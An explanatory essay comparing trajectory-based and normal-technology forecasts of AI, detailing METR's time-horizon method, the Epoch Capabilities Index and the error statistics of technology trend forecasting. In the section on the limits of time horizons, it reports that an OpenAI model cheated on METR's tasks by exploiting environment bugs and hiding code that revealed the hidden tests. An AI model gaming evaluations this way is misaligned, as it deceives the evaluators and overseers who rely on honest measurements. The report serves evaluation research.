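# Forecasting AI from its capability trends or from the history of earlier technologies

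## The dispute and the terms it uses

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) work mainly from one of two kinds of evidence. Some extrapolate from the rate at which AI systems have been improving, so they give little weight to a system's failures this year when forecasting the next five. Others start from the history of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which people use across the economy, which keep improving, and which lead to further inventions in the fields that adopt them. Those technologies took decades to change how people live and work, and these forecasters expect the same of AI. The first approach is the trajectory view. The second is the normal-technology view, named after *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute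 published in April 2025.

In July 2026 the political scientist Yascha Mounk interviewed Narayanan for the magazine Persuasion, and the two approaches conflicted over software engineering. Narayanan compared the job to a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing the product and taking responsibility when it fails. He said AI now writes most of the code, but this middle layer is perhaps a third of the work, and people still do the rest. Mounk asked how far this division of work was "a function of the stage of the technology". ChatGPT was three and a half years old, and by his account AI systems already rivalled the best engineers at writing code. He asked what would keep them from choosing the problems and checking the results within three, five or ten years.

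Mounk's question contains the two core premises of the trajectory view. The first is that capability, meaning what an AI system can do when tested, has risen fast and regularly enough to project forward. The second is that later systems will probably manage what present ones cannot, unless there is a specific reason for the failure to last. Many who hold the view add a third premise, that AI will soon do much of the research that improves AI, which will speed up progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published in April 2025, uses all three premises. So do some people who build AI systems. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 458*, that an unprecedented class of technology could arrive within two years. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reports that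 Clark sees a 60 percent chance that AI will cross the threshold of improving itself by 2028.

In a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a long chain of steps lies between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society, and that benefits and harms arise when people use AI, not when a laboratory develops it. They add that the slow steps depend on people, firms and institutions, and that a better model does not speed these steps up. They conclude that AI will take decades to transform society and that people will have many chances to steer the change.

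Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) had answered a version of Mounk's question a month before he asked it, in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. The essay denies that the outer layers of the job survive because of limits on AI's capability. Once a firm can hand a decision to AI, so can its competitors, and people move up to decisions that still give their firm an advantage. Societies can also choose, through law and custom, to keep a person accountable even after the technical need has gone. But the essay also relies on the fact that today's AI is too unreliable for a team to ship critical code without understanding it. That reason does depend on the current stage of the technology, so Mounk's question applies to it. The argument from collective choice would still hold with better models, provided that people keep making that choice.

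### Three questions behind "just a tool"

The slogan that AI is "just a tool" conflates three questions, and a confident answer to one does not settle the others. The questions are whether capabilities will keep rising, how fast capabilities turn into effects on society, and whether AI will remain something that people use and control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI capability is close to their opponents', but they expect change to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they forecast gradual effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan described capabilities in software engineering and AI research as advancing very rapidly.

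Their claim about control is more complicated because part of it is a recommendation. The original essay presents "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They write that AI is a tool "that we can and should remain in control of". Evidence about what AI systems do bears on whether we can remain in control but not on whether we should, and their case relies substantially on the "should". In his keynote, Narayanan calls the prospect of AI systems that own and run companies dystopian, whether or not those systems share human values. He treats it as something for policy to prevent, rather than as impossible.

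Other people combine the answers differently. Mounk told Narayanan that they agreed about the speed of the change, and that his own doubts were about its eventual scale. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic who writes as oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a reader can coherently accept their economic case without their safety case, and the arguments for the two barely overlap. The economic case is that better models will not remove the barriers to adoption, and the safety case is that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of training AI to act on human values and intentions.

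None of this is a claim that AI is overhyped, though readers often take it that way, partly because Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book, *AI Snake Oil* (2024), exposed AI products that do not work. Watters (2026), a critic of AI in education, remarks in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that calling the same technology normal is a very different claim, at least rhetorically. The 2025 essay compares AI to electricity in its second sentence, and Narayanan told Mounk that he and Kapoor are "not AI skeptics".

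The two claims also depend on different evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many users were disappointed, and interest in the normal-technology essay surged. Narayanan and Kapoor told these new readers that they had possibly misunderstood it, and that a weak release should not raise anyone's confidence in the view, nor should a breakthrough the next day lower it. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped, however, has to take both kinds of event into account.

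Insulating the thesis from model releases also makes it less informative. The authors call its core almost tautological, and hardly anyone disagrees if it claims only that a causal chain runs from capability to impact. The contestable parts are the estimate that this process will take decades and the claim that the main limits lie outside AI systems, where better technical design can't remove them. Narayanan also qualifies these claims. In the keynote he defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

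### From invention to diffusion

Much of the dispute over speed arises because people use one word, usually "adoption", for several different events. Narayanan and Kapoor take their terms from diffusion-of-innovations theory, the study of how new practices spread through a society. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, pair the stages with the kinds of measurement that suit them. The table applies the stages to coding agents and adds deployment, which comes between the finished product and anyone's decision to use it.

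| Term | Meaning | Coding agents as the example | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | New AI methods that raise capability | Researchers train a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text, to write and debug code | Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) |
| Innovation | Products and applications that use the methods | A company builds an agent with which the model can read a project's files, edit them and run tests | Uplift studies (how much the product helps its users) |
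| Deployment | Making a capability available to users | The company switches the agent on for its subscribers | Number of people with access |
| Adoption | A decision by a person, team or firm to use the product | An engineering team gives the agent part of its daily work | Surveys |
| Diffusion | The social process through which adoption spreads, including any changes it requires in firms, norms and laws | Agents become routine across the industry, and firms reorganise around them | Economic indicators |

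A forecast that goes straight from benchmark scores to job losses therefore skips most of the steps in the table. The two sides dispute whether those steps take months or decades.

Narayanan divides the last part of the process into early adoption and adaptation. During early adoption, users learn what a product is good for. Programmers, for example, began with "vibe coding", in which they accepted whatever the model wrote, and have since moved to more disciplined methods for software that has to work. Adaptation comes later, when organisations change their structure. He speculates that software might one day be custom-made for each person or team, and that firms might build their own and have little need for software companies. In July 2026 he said that adaptation takes decades and had not really started, even in software engineering.

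Deployment causes the most confusion, because a company can now put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people on the day of release, and observers often count this as rapid adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor object in AI as Normal Technology that access does not show who uses a capability, for how long or for what. Their example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

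The 1% figure illustrates the distinction, but it is weaker evidence that people adopt AI slowly than it seems. The same guide reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a product change removed an obstacle that had persisted through a year of access. Such changes will close some gaps between deployment and use, but not those caused by constraints such as a hospital's liability rules, and the figure doesn't show which kind is more common. The authors also concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster than it was for the internet, when users had to wait for computers and connections to become affordable.

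### Common ground, and what remains in dispute

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop at which people from both camps looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement with Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

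The statement's central term is strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as AI that can learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, work autonomously and coordinate with other AI systems at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. When AI takes over one task, people move to another, and when it speeds up one part of research, another part limits overall progress. Both sides also agree that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, things would not be normal at all afterwards.

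Part of that agreement follows from the definition. The usual reassurance about automation is that displaced workers shift to new tasks, but strong AGI is by definition at least as good as people at making that shift. The boundary is less sharp in a footnote giving the *AI 2027* view, which allows that AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives if it reaches top-human level in most jobs well before it does so in nearly all of them.

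The two sides also expect most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, meaning that AI systems will match or beat human experts on them. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system would do this on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, three leading models of 2025. They disagree about what such a result would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor construct validity because the tests do not measure the work they stand for, so an AI system can beat people at repairing software in a test and still be unable to replace a software engineer. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 more years. *AI 2027* accepts that a gap exists between scores and usefulness but considers it smaller, and it treats some of the tests as important evidence of how close AI is to automating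 AI research.

Neither side would be much surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think such failures will plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer.

The deepest disagreement is over where strong AGI could come from. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a joint property of a system and its environment, so they doubt that a company can produce it in the laboratory, for example by training ever larger language models. They think the system would have to learn from feedback in the real world, and that the pace of that feedback would limit progress. Narayanan's slides cite self-driving cars, which took decades, as a precedent. *AI 2027* treats current developments as early signs of strong AGI. It forecasts continuous, rapid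 progress that accelerates sharply once AI fully automates AI research, and it gives strong AGI a better-than-even chance of arriving within a decade.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. Slower development and deployment could still fit the framework.

The other camp's dates have moved more than once. When *AI 2027* appeared, the median forecasts for strong AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. By the joint statement seven months later, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033. In the spring of 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians about a year and a half earlier for a milestone close to strong AGI, AI that at least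 equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their main reason was that coding had progressed faster than they expected.

In August 2026 AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again and judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It also said explicitly that its forecasts now assume AI will be developed as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. This makes them hard to compare with its 2025 forecasts. Readers who expect regulation or a pause would expect the milestones later than the published medians.

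## How AI capability trends are measured

Extending a trend in AI capability requires a scale that covers both the systems of 2019 and those of 2026. A single benchmark rarely does, because a test that challenges one generation of models is too hard for the generation before it and soon too easy for the one after. Two measures avoid this problem, and most quantitative versions of the trajectory view rely on one or both. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by how long skilled humans take to do the tasks it can complete. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one index.

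### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers start with a suite of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. The suite METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Every task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

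The researchers then find out how long each task takes a skilled person. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. These people start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would, so a "two-hour task" may take someone who already knows the project much less than two hours. Where METR has no reliable human time, a researcher usually estimates how long the task would take.

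An AI model then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve whose values always lie between 0 and 1. If t is the length of the task, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter b sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two reduces a model's odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. The fitting procedure chooses h and b separately for each model so that the curve matches the model's record as closely as possible. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of close variants. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) writes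 the same curve with natural logarithms, so its slope parameter is b divided by ln 2.

Take Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On the original suite of 170 tasks, METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so at 27 minutes the expression b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln 4, which is 1.386. The two horizons are log₂(289/27) = 3.42 doublings apart, and so

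b = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405

A one-hour task is log₂(289/60) = 2.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. The predicted success rate is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.405 × 2.27)) ≈ 0.71

With this value of b, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only about a third. On this curve, a model with a horizon of nearly five hours fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and has a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task. The curve also implies a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

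The 50% figure is also an average, and success rates vary considerably between tasks of the same length. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. The model always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its outcomes depended more on its particular weaknesses than on chance.

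The hours in a time horizon measure how much human work a task represents. People often take them for the time an AI system can work unattended, a reading METR (2026) rejects in a January note by one of the original paper's main authors. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### The series and its doubling times

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to log₂ h against release date for the models that set a new record. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth in h, and if the line rises by s doublings a day, the doubling time is 1/s days. The table gives some of the points on the current suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) published the values up to Claude Opus 4.5 when it released the suite in January.

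| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9 min) |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5 min) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min (32–106 min) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min–8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min) |
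| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | on METR's chart since May 2026 | at least 16 h |

The January values are slightly too high for the strongest models. METR's fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizon for weak models and raise it for strong ones. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, reducing recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's October 2026 data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 about 4.9 hours. This is close to the 4 hours 49 minutes from the original suite only by coincidence, since both the tasks and the fitting had changed. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

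METR calculated from the January data that the horizon had a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 respectively.

Much of the difference comes from the first two rows of the table, which show that GPT-4's horizon barely changed between March and November 2023. A trend line that begins in 2023 includes this flat stretch, while one that begins in 2024 starts just before the steep climb. A line that begins in 2019 also includes the slower growth before GPT-4. As a rough check from the table, the horizon doubled 6.5 times in the 32 months from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, or about once every five months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled about every four months.

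A later start date makes the estimate more current but bases it on fewer models. METR re-estimated only 14 models on the new suite, 11 of them record-setters. It gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure but none for the 89-day figure, which is less certain.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. On the original suite, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The newer suite lowered the estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper without any change in the models. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better overall.

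METR's original headline figure was a doubling time of seven months, and its tentative estimate for 2024 alone was four months, according to its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). News reports often quote the four-month figure, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes that figure, rather than seven months, to METR's original plot. Growth since 2024 has been close to the faster rate. The next section discusses whether it will continue.

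The same 2025 study looked for comparable trends outside METR's own tasks, in areas such as self-driving and computer use, although the data there were often less robust. Time horizons doubled every two to six months in software and reasoning tasks, but only about every 20 months in self-driving. Their lengths also differed widely between fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so "AI has a time horizon of twelve hours" is shorthand for a claim about particular kinds of software tasks. Critics such as Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argue that horizons on real research work are far shorter.

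### Where the time horizon stops working

The suite has too few long tasks for the newest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. No task exceeds 30 hours. If a model passes most of the long tasks, there is little evidence of where its success rate would fall to one half, so the estimate depends on the fitted curve. METR (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" in its February progress report, within weeks of releasing the suite. Since May, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

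Near this edge, a model's 50% horizon depends partly on its occasional failures on very easy tasks, and removing those failures can lower it. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The failures had made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve was steeper, so it stayed above 80% up to longer tasks but reached 50% at shorter ones.

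A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. When METR used only its private tasks, which developers cannot have seen, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that the model had not trained on the public tasks, as such a drop would usually suggest, and METR's simple checks found no sign that it had memorised them. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks at which the model was unusually good. METR concludes that the measure is probably this noisy because it relies on small numbers of tasks.

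Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the longest estimates are likely to be too high, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this could lower Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25% to 40%, although METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

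Cheating has caused an even larger problem. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some runs, for example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

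- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours
- 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR's standard method gives the lowest figure, which will be too low if GPT-5.6 Sol could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. Discarding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to assess one model, but because the judgment relied partly on the trend, the model cannot count as independent evidence that the trend continued.

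### Why the slope is sturdier than the horizons

These errors affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every human time in the suite were twice its true value, every model's horizon would double. Each point on the logarithmic plot would move up by the same distance, so the slope of the line, and therefore the doubling time, would not change. The slope is wrong only if the error differs between short and long tasks, or between weak and strong models.

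*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how uncertainty in the human task times affects METR's results by carrying it through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The analysis could not test for one possible bias. If METR's stronger contractors worked on the harder tasks, the times for long tasks would be too short relative to the others, and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.

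A different objection is to using human time as a measure of difficulty for AI. METR fits its curve on the assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the difficulty of each task length from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose in a nearly straight line outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

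The leading models crossed the easy stretch of the scale between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may come from the scale itself. The scale can't account for all of it, because the horizon kept doubling about every four months even though every record since Claude 3.7 Sonnet lies above 30 minutes, where the scale is reliable.

METR has since built harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, on which the models did less well when the work called for judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon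 has been doubling every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between METR's January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

The new figure suggests that growth did not slow when the old suite ran out of long enough tasks. But METR estimated how long the added tasks would take people, and the cost of timing several skilled people on each task is a serious obstacle at this length. The slope therefore depends increasingly on whether researchers' estimates stay equally accurate as tasks get longer.

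### Benchmarks that fill up

Ordinary benchmarks have a simpler limit, because they can measure little further progress once models approach full marks. The table shows two well-known examples and one task from METR's suite. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, contains 164 short programming problems, and MATH contains 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions.

| Test | Early score | Later score | Interval |
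|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0% (GPT-3, July 2021) | 90% (GPT-4o, May 2024) | 34 months |
| MATH | 7% (best model, March 2021) | 95% (o1, September 2024) | 42 months |
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning, a task in METR's suite | 0% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | 100% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | 3 months |

The last row covers a single task, which METR picked out while investigating why the newer model had done so well, so it doesn't show that models now reach top scores on benchmarks ten times faster. Performance on one task can go from failure to success between two models, whereas scores on a benchmark with hundreds of problems of varying difficulty rise gradually.

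Once models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, their scores no longer separate a slightly better model from a much better one, and mistakes in the answer key start to affect scores more than differences between models do. Researchers then move to a harder test, on which scores begin near zero again. A chart of scores on any one benchmark therefore rises and then flattens, even if the underlying ability grows steadily.

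### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index recovers that underlying growth by linking benchmarks together. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed to compare students who have sat different tests. The expected score of model m on benchmark j is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all of these values together from a large table of scores. The table can have many gaps. GPT-4 and a model of late 2026 need not have taken any of the same tests, provided that models released between them link the older tests to the newer ones.

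This is almost the same equation as METR's, with capability in place of the logarithm of the horizon and benchmark difficulty in place of the logarithm of task length. METR measures difficulty by the time people need, which gives its results a unit anyone can understand but requires expensive human testing. Epoch instead infers difficulty from AI models' scores, so it can use any benchmark that enough models have been tested on, but its points have no meaning outside the index. Fithian's analysis combines the two by estimating difficulty from AI results and then checking how closely it tracks the time people need.

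Epoch sets the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. A model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, just as a day at 15°C is not 50% hotter than one at 10°C.

Epoch estimates that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so each year adds about 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The effect on a benchmark's score depends on the benchmark's slope, a. If the best model now scores 50% on a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a gain of 14 index points would raise the score to about 80% in a year, and another 14 would raise it to 94% the year after. By the same calculation, the best score was 20% a year ago and 6% two years ago. The benchmark score would go from 6% to 94% in four years, rising fastest in the middle, while capability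 on the index grew at a constant rate. A sudden jump on one benchmark, or a plateau near full marks, is therefore poor evidence that overall progress has sped up or slowed down.

The index covers only what its benchmarks measure, and nearly all of them consist of tasks with checkable answers. The scores of the strongest models also depend on the few benchmarks that are still hard for them, because a near-perfect score gives little indication of how far a model's capability exceeds the test. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November 2026, but that neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees on a set of real work tasks.

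AI companies have started to keep their own versions of the index, with different results. OpenAI's rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, slightly faster than Epoch's, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. Anthropic's shows a much sharper change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the company's progress with unusual access to internal information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes an estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

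The Anthropic figure is the strongest sign of acceleration on an index of this kind, but outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning around it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The figure also covers only Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, whereas Epoch's 14 points a year describe the best score from any developer. One company's scores can rise faster because it is catching up with its rivals, or because its internal models are further ahead of its public ones than before. If Anthropic's faster rate reflects the whole frontier, Epoch's public index should also rise faster as those models and their competitors come out.

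## Why judge AI by its trajectory, and when a trend can be trusted

The trajectory view uses measurements such as METR's time horizon and Epoch's index to make a forecast. The argument has four steps:

1. AI capability has risen at a regular rate for several years.
2. The causes of that rise will continue over the period of the forecast.
3. No ceiling is near enough to stop the rise in that period.
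4. A task that defeats today's AI systems is therefore poor evidence about the systems of two or three years from now.

Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo and MuZero at DeepMind, published a well-known version of this argument, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, on 27 September 2025. He was replying to commentators who thought AI progress had stalled. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* quotes his comparison with early 2020, when the growth in Covid-19 cases already made the coming pandemic obvious but politicians and journalists did not act accordingly. He thinks people repeat the mistake when they watch AI botch a programming task and conclude that it will never do such work as well as a person.

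Schrittwieser also made a prediction that others could check. He extended METR's trend and expected AI models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, so the horizon passed his mark early. (As a horizon counts human working time, this doesn't show that the model can work unattended for eight hours.)

The comparison with Covid also shows the limits of extrapolation. An epidemic grows exponentially because each infected person infects more than one other. That growth must eventually slow, as the virus runs out of people to infect or people change their behaviour. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that nobody can calculate an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it arrives. Forecasts are reliable for a short period, after which the possible paths diverge extremely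 fast. Someone who extrapolated in February 2020 was right about March but could not have known when the peak would come.

The fourth step also needs a restriction, because a rising trend is a reason to discount a failure only if the trend measures the ability involved. METR's horizon covers software tasks, and its comparable figure for self-driving doubled only about every 20 months. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an article in the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, praises much of METR's technical work but objects to people who used the graph to predict that AI would soon do most messy cognitive tasks longer than an hour. The objection does not dispute the software trend, but it implies that predictions about other abilities need separate evidence.

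### What the record of other technologies supports

Engineers have made forecasts from charts like METR's since Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six rules for forecasting the costs of technologies, using data on 62 of them. The test was hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data up to some past date and comparing it with what happened next. The best forecasts came from Wright's law, which holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A general form of Moore's law, which holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well.

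A rule can beat its rivals and still miss by a wide margin. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. An ordinary trend line treats every deviation as temporary, so a technology that has got ahead of the line should fall back to it. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + n

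Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and n is a random shock. Nothing pulls the cost back to an old line. A lucky year gives the technology a permanent lead, the next forecast starts from the new position, and the shocks accumulate. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster uses, and τ the number of years ahead, then

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

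The term τ comes from the accumulating shocks, which partly cancel each other out. The term τ²/m comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the drift itself. Even a small error in the estimated drift grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast is, and nothing cancels it. With five years of data, the typical error is about 1.5K one year ahead, 4.5K five years ahead and 7.7K ten years ahead.

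The cost of transistors, for example, fell by 0.50 a year on the natural logarithmic scale, or about 39%, with a K of 0.24. A five-year forecast from five years of data would put the cost at 8% of its starting value, with a typical error of a factor of 2.9 either way, so the range is 3% to 24%. Even at 24%, the cost would have fallen by about three-quarters, so the forecast is a dependable guide to whether the cost will fall but only a rough guide to how far.

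Farmer and Lafond tested this approach on 53 technologies. Trends sometimes broke, but not so sharply or so often that forecasting became useless. Expert judgement was not obviously better. For several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

The data lend only limited support to AI forecasts. Farmer and Lafond collected whatever series they could find, then dropped 13 of the 66, including nuclear power, because the costs had not clearly fallen, so their results describe technologies that were already improving. The results also concern costs, which have a natural unit, unlike the difficulty of a task.

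The faster a technology improved, the more erratic its progress was. In Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. The fastest improver in their data was DNA sequencing, at 0.84 a year. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows by 1.93 a year. Extending the line that far would give a K of about 1.5, so in a typical year the horizon would end up at more than four times its expected value or less than a quarter of it. Because this rate is far outside their data, the estimate is better evidence that faster growth makes a forecast riskier than of how much riskier.

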